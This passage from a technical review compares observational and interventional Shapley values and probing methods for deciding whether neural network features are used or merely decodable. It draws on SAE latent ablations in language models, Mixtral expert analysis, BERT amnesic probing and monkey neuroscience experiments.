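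They also found that conditioning on exact feature values gives every feature the same Shapley value if no feature's recorded values repeat. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves only the input under study, so whichever feature joins first gets all the credit, and averaging over orders splits that credit equally. This problem affects neural activations because they are continuous numbers that rarely repeat exactly, apart from the zeros of SAE latents. An observational analysis of activations therefore needs smoothing or a model of how they vary together, and its results depend on that choice.

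Rozenfeld (2024) takes the objection further in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the model uses only the second, with weight β₂. The unused feature then has an observational Shapley value of (ρ/2)·β₂·x₁, where x₁ is the feature's value. Rozenfeld shows that, with two features, the observational Shapley values are the average of those obtained by assuming that the first feature causes the second and those obtained by assuming the reverse. He concludes that the method treats correlation as causation and is unsound.

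This conclusion holds if we want credit to describe causes. A researcher who only wants to know which features carry information about the output need not read the values causally. But the objection is decisive if the values are meant to measure reliance. In the example network, z drives both x₁ and x₃, neither causes the other, and changing x₃ alone never changes the output.

Janzing and colleagues' argument applies well to features in the same layer, because units in one layer of a feedforward network do not affect one another. Applying it across layers takes more care, because setting an early feature normally changes the later features that depend on it. An analysis that holds those later features fixed measures only the part of the early feature's effect that does not pass through them.

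### Combinations of features that never occur

Interventional values are also problematic because they require the model's output on combinations of features that may never occur. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independent features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They define the observational Shapley value as correct, so their approximations are more accurate in the sense of being closer to it. Janzing and colleagues instead measured, in simulations and on smartphone sensor data, how far each method's values fell from wₖ times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the interventional value for a linear model. Their comparison therefore shows how much the methods differ, but not which target is right.

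*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives stronger evidence of harm. The "data manifold" is the region of feature space that real inputs occupy. The researchers generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same binary variable. In the remaining outliers, the first five features took the opposite value. A tree-based detector found every outlier. A correct explanation should give the five largest credits to the five features with opposite values. Interventional explanations failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when noise was minimal and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Observational explanations failed far less often.

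The interventional method failed because combining features from different data points creates new outliers. The detector responds to these outliers, and the calculation counts its responses as evidence about the original point. An outlier detector is especially prone to this error because it is designed to respond to unusual combinations, but the same error could occur in a neural network with a component that responds to conflicts between its features.

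The mismatch can be large for redundant activations. When the private noise in the example network has a variance of 0.01, the difference between x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.14 on natural inputs, but 1.42 when the two values come from unrelated inputs. The linear readout treats both cases the same way, so its interventional values remain correct, but a nonlinear network may treat them differently. Suppose, with the usual private noise and normal distributions, that the network adds an extra term whenever x₁ and x₃ differ by more than 3. This happens on about one natural input in 45,000, but on about 6% of the combinations in which x₁ and x₃ come from different inputs. The extra term does depend on x₃, but most of the credit x₃ receives for it would come from combinations that almost never occur on natural inputs.

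Frye and colleagues also object that interventional values can differ between models that behave identically on real data. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, then fine-tuned it to reduce its dependence on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data and had similar observational values, but the interventional value of sex fell to zero after fine-tuning. Frye and colleagues see this as a way to hide bias, since the fine-tuned network can recover information about sex from other features.

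Someone auditing the decisions should care about that information, however it reaches the output. But the zero is correct if the question is whether changing a person's recorded sex would change the prediction. The same distinction applies to activations. If x₁ and x₃ were exact copies, one network could use x₁ and another x₃ without any difference in behaviour on natural inputs. Observational values would be equal for the two networks, so a researcher who plans to ablate x₃ needs interventional values to tell which feature the network uses.

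In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs and calculated Shapley values from the gains in accuracy. These values agreed with the original forest's observational values. Frye and colleagues explain that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its observational values depend only on how well each set of features predicts the label. Observational values are therefore a useful measure of decodability but a poor guide to which features the model uses.

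Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a catch-22. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) look for a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They argue that observational values depend too heavily on the data distribution, and propose interventions that stay on the data manifold. This should remove the artificial mismatches, but it can give x₃ credit again. If the permitted states exclude those in which x₃ is far from x₁ and x₂, setting x₃ also restricts the values x₁ and x₂ can take.

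*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens Sundararajan and Najmi's requirement, guaranteeing a feature zero credit only if changing it affects neither the model's output nor the probability density of the input. The guarantee does not cover x₃, because moving it away from x₁ and x₂ makes the state less probable.

### Explaining the model or the data

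Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of value function depends on what the researcher wants to explain, because interventional values are "true to the model" and observational values are "true to the data". Their example is a linear model that predicts five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it among the features to be credited, it received observational credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

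They support each side with an experiment. For the model's side, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their means in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change produced by resetting a feature to its mean, but it does confirm that interventional values are the right ones for predicting the effects of edits.

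One experiment tested which kind of Shapley value better identifies the features that determine the outcome in the data. It used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes plus noise. With a lasso fitted to these data, ranking the genes by observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional values, because the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and may pick the wrong one. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which combines lasso and ridge penalties and so spreads weight over correlated genes, brought similar gains with interventional values. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

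The problem in the gene experiment can also arise when researchers fit a regression to a network's activations. The network's readout then corresponds to the 40 true genes, and the regression approximates that readout. Interventional values calculated on the regression describe the regression, including any mistakes it makes about the network. When x₁ is missing from the example network's data, the regression gives x₃ a weight of 0.44, so x₃ gets interventional credit for 0.16 of the output's variance. To learn what the network uses, researchers have to run the network itself on the edited states.

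Intervening is easier on activations than on properties of people or cells, because a researcher can replace any activation, run the remaining layers and record the output. The interventional game is therefore the right one under the definition of reliance used here. The off-manifold objection still applies, but it concerns the size and kind of edit, and researchers can vary both to check how much the result depends on them.

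### Keeping and removing SAE latents

Ma and colleagues ran such a game on SAE latents in three main models: Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. A coalition was the subset of these 16 that they kept, and they subtracted the contributions of the others from the activation. They left everything else unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a measure of behaviour, such as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They sampled 384 coalitions per prompt, including each latent with 50% probability, and used 256 for fitting and 128 for testing.

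Their question was whether the effects of single latents add up. Let g(S) be the behaviour when the model keeps coalition S, and let a(S) be the best approximation of the form a₀ plus one fixed number for each latent in S. The first-order SAE additivity residual is

SAR₁ = E[(g(S) − a(S))²] / Var(g(S))

where the average and the variance run over coalitions. A residual of 0.05 means that single-latent effects explain 95% of the variation in behaviour. The residual is zero if the remaining computation is linear over the tested states, as it would be in the example network.

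For the six behaviours at one fixed layer per model, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single-latent effects explained roughly 92% to 98.5% of the variation. Interactions were often larger in earlier layers. When Llama compared two numbers, for example, the residual was 0.32 at layer 8 and 0.056 at layer 21. Arbitrary directions mostly showed the same decrease, so part of the trend is probably due to less computation remaining after later layers.

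Ma and colleagues obtained those arbitrary directions by rotating the 16 selected contributions into 16 mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. The advantage of SAE latents over rotations varied widely across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. It was large for subject-verb agreement in Mistral, where the median residual was 0.022 for the latents and 0.120 for the rotations, but negligible for Mistral's comparison of two numbers, where the medians were 0.065 and 0.066.

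Adding a term for each pair of latents raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual behaviour on held-out coalitions from 0.978 to 0.996. The pair terms did better in every combination than the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms, so pairs account for much of the interaction and the extra flexibility alone does not explain the gain.

Two further results from Ma and colleagues bear on the off-manifold objection. In nine of the combinations, they halved the amount removed from each latent, and the residual fell in eight. Some of the interaction at full strength therefore depends on how far the edit moves the activation. They also tested additions instead of removals, using 16 steering directions in Llama and measuring accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The residual was 0.64, so single effects explained only about a third of the variation. Including pairwise terms lowered it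 to 0.39 overall but raised it in five of the 14 subject areas. Larger departures from natural states may explain some of the difference between adding and removing, but the steering directions were also spread over 16 layers, and accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

The game includes each latent with probability one half, so most coalitions are about half full, whereas a Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight. If there are no interactions beyond pairs, a latent's average effect is the same under both schemes. The small residuals therefore suggest that interventional Shapley values would often be close to the single-latent effects in these models. These values would still measure credit relative to a fixed background, in which any near-duplicates outside the selected 16 latents stay active.

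Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, group neurons in fine-tuned language models by their pairwise interactions. One of their scores is the loss from ablating two neurons together minus the summed losses from ablating each alone. They interpret positive scores as cooperation and negative scores as redundancy. However, two neurons that each suffice alone would get a positive score, because only removing both has an effect. Two neurons that are useful only together would get a negative score, because removing either one causes the whole loss. Groups with high scores may therefore contain redundant neurons.

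### Removing neurons and experts

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculate Shapley values for units inside a network by multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. They sample random orders of the units, disable the units outside each coalition and average how much each unit adds to performance. This is an interventional game with a baseline of zero, because a disabled neuron's activation is set to zero whatever its usual value.

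The first experiments used small networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not. Removing the other 160 had no effect on the penalised networks and a slight effect on the unpenalised ones. The penalties, especially the lasso, had concentrated the computation in a few neurons that contributed to many digits.

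An entropy index measures how distributed the contributions are. Each unit's share is its squared value divided by the sum of all the squared values. The index is the entropy of these shares divided by the highest possible entropy, so it is 1 when all units contribute equally and 0 when only one contributes. In the example network, the index is 0.67 with interventional values and 0.92 with observational values, which make reliance look more distributed than it is because they credit an unused feature.

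In unpenalised networks with up to 50 neurons, the average size of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. With a lasso penalty, the correlation was high at every network size. The weights in the unpenalised networks may still have had a considerable effect on the output, because the value function was accuracy, and a neuron can change the digits' scores considerably without changing which digit has the highest score.

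Dixit and colleagues then analysed Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight "experts", and the model uses two of them for each token. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts and measured performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert near the start of the network mattered for all three. Average accuracy was 87.8%, and removing this expert reduced it by 16%, whereas removing all the other experts in its layer made little difference. In later layers, the important experts differed between kinds of task.

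They also tested whether the arithmetic values predicted performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the full model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The values therefore carried over to new problems, which is good evidence that they reflect something the model relies on. They are less informative about the low-ranked experts because, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge, individual contributions do not show whether two units have overlapping functions. If a network needs only one of several interchangeable units, each gets only a share of the credit, even in an interventional game.

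The off-manifold objection is also serious here. Half of the coalitions in a random order contain fewer than half of the experts, and on average these lack more than half of the top 40. Many of the coalitions probably performed badly, so the average includes what an expert adds to a severely damaged model. The calculation took almost nine days on one Nvidia A100 processor, even with the model's weights compressed to four bits.

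The method can also assign separate credit for each part of an output. In a network that generates faces, Dixit and colleagues calculated how much each of 1,987 filters contributed to every pixel and grouped filters with similar contributions. Removing a group responsible for teeth produced faces with closed-lip smiles, not faces with a gap in place of the teeth. The pixel credits identified the filters the network used for teeth, but not what it would draw without them.

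## When can no covariation measure tell use from decodability?

Correlation, regression, canonical correlation and observational Shapley values depend only on the joint distribution of activations and outputs (how often each combination of values occurs). If two networks have the same joint distribution, these measures give them identical scores, even if the networks use different features. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the networks, because even unlimited data would only reveal the exact distribution they share. A more flexible predictor can't either, because it learns from the same distribution.

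### Exact duplicates

If we set the private noise in the example network to zero, x₁, x₂ and x₃ all equal z on every input. Compare this network, A, with a network B that reads only x₃ and x₄:

A: y = x₁ + x₂ + x₄

B: y = 2x₃ + x₄

A and B both output 2z + x₄ on every input, so they produce the same data. But if we lower x₃ by one unit and leave the other features alone, A's output stays the same and B's falls by 2.

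| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weight in A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Readout weight in B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with y, A or B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| R² lost when dropped, A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Ridge weight with a very weak penalty, A or B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Observational Shapley value, A or B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Interventional Shapley value in A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
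| Interventional Shapley value in B | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Only the interventional values distinguish A from B, because they use states that never occur in the data, such as those where x₃ differs from x₁.

Any three weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ that sum to 2 fit the data perfectly, including 5, −4 and 1. Ridge regression splits the total equally because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so the split comes from the penalty, not the network. The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute values, which is the same for every split without negative weights, so which of these splits it returns depends on the software.

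The data still determine the total weight of the three features, which is 2, and their share of the output's variance, which is 0.8. They also determine that raising all three features together by one unit would raise the output by 2 in either network. In general, two linear readouts w and w′ fit the same data equally well when Σ(w − w′) = 0. The data therefore determine the effect of an edit only if it moves the activations in a direction in which they already vary, which is true of moving all three features together but not of moving x₃ alone.

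Other exact linear relations between features cause the same problem. For example, if a researcher measures 1,000 directions in a layer of 768 neurons, each direction is a weighted sum of the same 768 activations, so Σ has no inverse however many inputs the researcher collects. The researcher may also be unable to change one direction while holding the other 999 fixed, in which case reliance on that direction is undefined. Duplicate neurons don't have this second problem, because a researcher can edit one neuron without changing its copy.

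### When the data do determine reliance

For a linear readout, regression recovers the true weights if every feature has some private variance, the researcher has recorded every feature that the readout uses, the regression has the right form and there is enough data. Any amount of private variance is enough in principle, though near-duplicate features can require a very large sample.

A missing feature creates the same kind of ambiguity as exact duplicates. With the usual private noise and x₁ unrecorded, the regression gave weights of 1.44, 0.44 and 1 to x₂, x₃ and x₄. A second network could actually have those weights and add an independent, unrecorded signal with a variance of 0.36. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two networks produce the same joint distribution of recorded features and outputs, so no analysis of those recordings can determine whether the network itself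 gives x₃ a weight of 0.44.

If the form of the readout is unknown, a flexible predictor can replace the linear one, but it learns the network's behaviour only in states that the data cover. The extra term described earlier appears on one natural input in 45,000, so a dataset of a few thousand inputs would probably contain no examples of it, leaving the fitted predictor unable to learn it.

These conditions also assume that the features affect the output and not the reverse. *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* (2022), a review, describes a debate in neuroscience over whether choice correlations arise because sensory activity drives the decision or because higher areas send the decision back. A similar problem arises in language models, because each token a model generates becomes an input to its later activations. Researchers can avoid it by using only activations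 computed before the output they want to explain.

### Whether new inputs can supply the missing variance

Features that are identical on one dataset may differ on another, and a single new input can be enough to distinguish A from B. If x₁ and x₂ are one unit above their means while x₃ and x₄ are at theirs, the output is 2 above its mean in A and at its mean in B. But x₁ and x₂ still have the same value on this input, so it determines only the sum of their weights.

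The new inputs must make the features differ from one another. Holding the label fixed doesn't do this, because it removes the variation the features share without adding any of their own. If z is the label in this example, fixing it leaves x₁, x₂ and x₃ constant, and we can learn nothing about any of them from a regression.

Sometimes no input can separate the features. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias have equal activations on every possible input, so a researcher can separate them only by editing the activations directly.

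A related problem arises when a wide layer has few inputs. Suppose 200 neurons all compute functions of the same two numbers. Their activations always lie on a two-dimensional surface in a 200-dimensional space. If the surface curves enough, the activations still vary in all 200 directions, so regression can recover a linear readout. But if the readout may be nonlinear, we can't determine what it would do away from the surface, whatever inputs we choose. Yang and colleagues describe a similar expansion in the brain, where the cortex has many more neurons than the sensory organs that supply it, which makes its code highly redundant.

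New inputs can also change which features the network uses. A nonlinear network might rely on x₁ for ordinary prompts and on x₃ for the unusual prompts that separate the two, or use x₃ only as a backup when x₁ fails. Weights estimated from the unusual prompts would then be correct only for those prompts.

### A test of optimal readout that does not need the covariances

Neuroscientists can rarely measure Σ well enough to invert it. *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow et al., 2015) uses choice correlations to test how efficiently the brain reads its neurons, relying on a special case in which Σ cancels out.

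Suppose an animal estimates a stimulus from a weighted sum of neural responses. Its threshold ϑ is the smallest difference between two stimuli that it can judge correctly 68% of the time, which equals the standard deviation of its estimate. A single neuron's threshold is ϑₖ = sd(xₖ)/f′ₖ, where f′ₖ is again how much the neuron's average response changes with the stimulus. The best weights are w = ϑ²Σ⁻¹f′. Substituting them into the formula for the choice correlation gives

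choice correlation of neuron k = (Σw)ₖ / (sd(xₖ) · ϑ) = ϑ · f′ₖ / sd(xₖ) = ϑ/ϑₖ

If the readout is optimal, a neuron whose threshold is twice the animal's should have a choice correlation of 0.5, whatever the noise correlations are. Experimenters can check this by recording one neuron at a time.

Passing the test shows only that Σw is proportional to f′. Recovering the weights w from this requires the inverse of Σ, which the experimenter could not measure. When neurons are redundant, a readout can also come very close to passing while giving some of them zero weight.

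In the example network with three correlated features, the unread x₃ can have nearly the correlation predicted for an optimal readout. Let z be the stimulus plus shared noise of variance 1, and suppose the network estimates the stimulus as the average of x₁ and x₂. With the usual private noise, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.95 for all three features, but x₃ has a correlation of 0.84, so a precise experiment could detect that the readout is not optimal. When the private noise has a variance of 0.01, the prediction is 0.998 and x₃ has a correlation of 0.993, a gap few experiments could detect. The network's estimate is then almost as good as the best possible one, and the test correctly indicates this, but it does not reveal that the network never reads x₃.

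### Extending the test to nonlinear readouts

The linear test can be uninformative when an irrelevant property of the stimulus also varies. Yang and colleagues give the example of an edge-detecting neuron that responds positively to an edge at its preferred orientation and negatively when black and white are swapped. If both versions are equally common, its average response is the same for every orientation, so its linear choice correlation and its linear information about orientation may both be zero, even though the square of its response still depends on orientation.

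Yang and colleagues therefore apply the test to functions of the responses, such as squares and pairwise products. If the readout is optimal, the choice correlation of each function should equal the function's discriminability divided by the animal's. Discriminability is the separation between two stimuli relative to the noise, so this is the same ratio as before in different units.

They tested the prediction on two monkeys that saw a grating and judged whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide distribution. The best strategy is to square the grating's deviation from the average orientation, which requires a nonlinear readout of orientation signals. They recorded activity in the primary visual cortex and compared predicted with measured choice correlations for the responses, their squares and their pairwise products. The correlation between prediction and measurement ranged from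 0.53 to 0.76 in one monkey and from 0.72 to 0.83 in the other.

The slope of this relationship estimates the efficiency of the readout, with 1 being optimal. It was 0.75 in the first monkey and 0.96 in the second. The second monkey answered correctly 76% of the time, compared with 82% for an ideal observer of the stimulus. Since this monkey's readout was nearly optimal, most of the loss probably occurred before or at the recorded neurons.

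The relationship remained when Yang and colleagues shuffled responses between trials with nearly the same orientation, which removes the correlations in internal noise. For the squares and products, it almost disappeared when they shuffled responses between trials with different orientations. The variation that mattered for these nonlinear terms therefore came from the stimulus, which suggests that a similar test could work in artificial networks without internal noise.

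This test can't identify individual weights either. Yang and colleagues explain that adding redundant functions doesn't change the discriminability of each function or of the animal, so the predicted correlations are the same whether or not the brain reads the added functions. In a simulation, they generated choices with a standard neural network and tested them with polynomials that the network did not compute. The test still correctly identified the readout as near-optimal. An experimenter can therefore measure efficiency without knowing the brain's actual computation, but can learn little about that computation from a good match. Noisy feedback from the decision to the sensory neurons could also make a suboptimal readout look closer to optimal.

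Whether brains generally use optimal readouts is a separate question. Ni, Huang and colleagues (2022) propose in *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* that observers use one set of weights for many stimuli instead of the best weights for each task. They propose this because perception often improves when correlated variability falls, although overall changes in this variability should have little effect on an optimal readout.

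### Two brain areas and two opposite readouts

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues studied a case in which choice correlations and inactivation results seemed to conflict. Monkeys on a motion platform judged whether they were heading slightly left or right of straight ahead. In some trials the platform moved, and in others a moving pattern on a screen simulated the motion. The study compared 129 neurons in area MSTd with 88 in area VIP, both of which respond to self-motion. Neurons in the two areas had similar thresholds, but choice correlations were substantially larger in VIP.

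Silencing each area with the drug muscimol gave the opposite ranking. The monkeys' thresholds rose when MSTd was inactive but did not change significantly when VIP was inactive. The VIP recordings and inactivations came from different monkeys, so the researchers repeated the inactivation in another monkey, at sites where they had found neurons with high choice correlations, and got the same result.

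Later evidence also favours MSTd. *Vestibular System and Self-Motion* (2018) reports that weak electrical stimulation of MSTd altered heading judgements based on visual motion, but stimulating VIP did not. A more recent review, *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity* (2026), reports that stimulating or silencing MSTd affects visual judgements more strongly than judgements based on physical motion.

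To reconcile the two kinds of evidence, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues modeled the animal's estimate as a weighted sum of one estimate from each area, with weights a_M and a_V that sum to 1. This is similar to finding the total weight of a redundant block without dividing it among the block's members.

Let v_M and v_V be the variances of the two areas' estimates and κ their covariance. The researchers plotted the measured choice correlations in each area against the optimal prediction ϑ/ϑₖ. In their model, the slopes are

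β_M = (a_M·v_M + a_V·κ) / ϑ²

β_V = (a_V·v_V + a_M·κ) / ϑ²

Like a single feature's correlation with the output, each slope combines an area's own contribution with part of the other area's, because the two areas are correlated. When the platform moved, the slope was 1.11 in MSTd, consistent with the optimal value of 1, but 2.37 in VIP, which is inconsistent with that value.

Inactivation provides the variances. With VIP silent, only the MSTd estimate remains, so the squared threshold equals v_M. With MSTd silent, it equals v_V. If the two areas are uncorrelated, κ is zero and the weights follow from

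a_M/a_V = (β_M/β_V) · (v_V/v_M)

The first factor comes from choice correlations and the second from inactivation, so both experiments are needed. If κ is not zero, its value also affects the ratio. Nobody had measured the correlation between the two areas, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues worked out the weights under two models of the noise.

One model extrapolated from pairs of neurons recorded within each area. In this model, information grows with the number of neurons, and an optimal readout would avoid the noisiest patterns of activity, so choice correlations would be tiny. The measured correlations are large, which the model can explain only if the brain reads just the noisiest pattern in each area. The other model added noise that looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. No readout can average this noise away, so information stops growing as neurons are added. The researchers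 inferred the size of this noise from behaviour after inactivation and the choice correlations.

| For judgements of platform motion | Information grows | Information is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of MSTd's estimate | 15 | 5 |
| Variance of VIP's estimate | 45 | 38 |
| Covariance | 0 | 10 |
| Optimal size of a_M/a_V | 2.8 | 9 |
| Inferred size of a_M/a_V | 0.8 | 14 |

The brain gives VIP too much weight in the first model and too little in the second, yet both models explain why silencing VIP has little effect. With the first model's values, the threshold is about 4.1 when both areas are active and 3.9 when VIP is silent, because giving VIP too much weight raises the threshold about as much as giving it none. The best mixture would reach 3.4. In the second model, VIP has so little weight that the threshold stays at about 2.2 without it. Silencing MSTd raises the threshold to more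 than 6 in either model.

The table omits the signs of the ratios. In the second model, the covariance is larger than the variance of MSTd's estimate, so the best readout subtracts a little of VIP's estimate to cancel shared noise, just as the output a − 0.8b subtracts b. VIP's high choice correlations then come mainly from the noise it shares with MSTd.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the second model much more likely. Its readout captures about 80% of the available information, while the first model's readout would capture less than 1% from a population of 1,000 neurons. A brain that wasted so much information should be able to improve a lot with practice, but performance on such tasks usually levels off within weeks. The stimulation results also favor the second model, because VIP has more than half of the total weight in the first model, so stimulating it should bias the animal's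 choices.

The two models also make different predictions that can be tested without measuring the noise correlations. Under the first, partly silencing VIP should improve performance, because it moves the weights toward the optimum, and fully silencing it should roughly double the choice correlations in MSTd. Under the second, performance and choice correlations should change little. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues left these tests to future experiments. They also note that a third area may contribute to the decision, since silencing MSTd impaired the monkeys somewhat less than either model predicts.

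## In experiments, are the features that can be decoded the ones that drive behaviour?

Recordings of activations and outputs cannot distinguish networks A and B, but editing x₃ can. Several studies have therefore fitted a decoder to a network, edited the features it picks out and measured how the output changes. These edits often have weak effects, but a weak effect doesn't necessarily mean that the network ignores the feature.

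### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this test with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from the activations that feed BERT's word prediction. They projected out the directions the classifier used and fitted a new one, repeating this until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

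Removing many directions damages a model whatever information those directions carry, so the researchers also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
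| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far more often than guessing (59%), yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. The first row is less informative because 738 directions are nearly the whole 768-dimensional layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal, but with only six cases, only a very strong relationship could be detected.

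Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in these tests. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the test to individual SAE latents. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and recorded layer 20 activations at the last token of the prompt. They used an existing method to find a direction that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The method regresses activations on the truth label, so the direction resembles one of Haufe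 and colleagues' activation patterns more than a set of decoder weights.

They rejected an ordinary logistic-regression probe because the features it weighted most heavily changed with the penalty. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every penalty they tried. But only 7% of the features that ranked in the top 30 either without a penalty or with the strongest one ranked there in both cases.

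Let fᵢ be the activation of latent i, dᵢ the direction it adds to the layer's activations, and w the probe direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked all 16,384 latents in two ways:

- Probe alignment is the size of w · dᵢ, which is how far the probe's score moves when the latent rises by one unit.
- Gradient sensitivity is the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False".

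The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200. The overlaps expected by chance are 0.02 and 2.4, so the rankings are related, but their overall rank correlation was only 0.10.

The researchers then subtracted fᵢdᵢ for every latent in a chosen set, ran the remaining layers and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

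The example network shows how such a result can arise. Regressing the activations on z gives a probe direction proportional to (1, 1, 1, 0), while the gradient of the output is (1, 1, 0, 1). Features x₁ and x₂ have nonzero weight in both, x₃ only in the probe and x₄ only in the gradient. Setting x₃ to its mean changes the probe's score but not the output, whereas setting x₁ and x₂ to their means removes 82% of the output's variance.

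In Gemma, the effects of shared and probe-only latents differed less clearly. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%. The probe-only latents had several times the effect of random ones, so the model may well use some of them. However, the random latents were matched only in number. Most SAE latents are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing.

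In a test on 800 statements, the edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared latents supply evidence for "True". Part of the imbalance is there because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. The edit flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, which is a much smaller imbalance. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the edit did not make the model more honest.

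### Why activity matters as well as direction

Neither ranking accounts for how active a latent is. Removing latent i changes the probe's score by fᵢ(w · dᵢ) and the answer margin M by approximately fᵢ · ∂M/∂fᵢ, where fᵢ is the latent's activation. A latent with a large weight or gradient therefore has little effect if its activation is almost always near zero.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore tried a third selection. They gave each latent a number aᵢ between 0 and 1 and chose these numbers to make Σ aᵢfᵢ(w · dᵢ) match the probe's score as closely as possible, with a penalty on the sum of the aᵢ. This picks a small set of latents that accounts for most of the score on real prompts. It never uses the model's answers. With 16 latents in every set, the results were:

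| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by activity and alignment | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The third selection flipped nearly three times as many answers as the 16 best-aligned latents, and had only three latents in common with them.

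Covariance helps explain the difference. The squared error in this fit expands into terms that include the average product of every pair of latents' contributions, so the selection depends on how active the latents are and whether they tend to be active together. Ranking by w · dᵢ ignores both, much as truncating a weight matrix ignores how much the activations vary in each direction.

How active the latents are can't fully explain their effect on the answers. Removing the best-aligned latents took away 13.9% of the size of the layer's activations, while removing the shared latents took away only 5.7% but flipped twice as many answers. A latent's effect also depends on whether later layers use its direction.

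Projecting out the probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The direction therefore affected behaviour, so selecting latents by their contribution to the probe's score was a good strategy in this case. It would work less well for a probe whose direction didn't affect the model's answers. Removing the shared latents flipped two thirds as many answers as projecting out the direction, and Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these latents account for most of the direction's effect. But removing them changed the probe's score by only 5%, so they probably influence the answer mainly through other directions.

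As the researchers removed more of the shared latents, the flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the later ones pushed the answer the other way. A set can therefore have a low flip rate even when its latents have large effects, if those effects cancel out.

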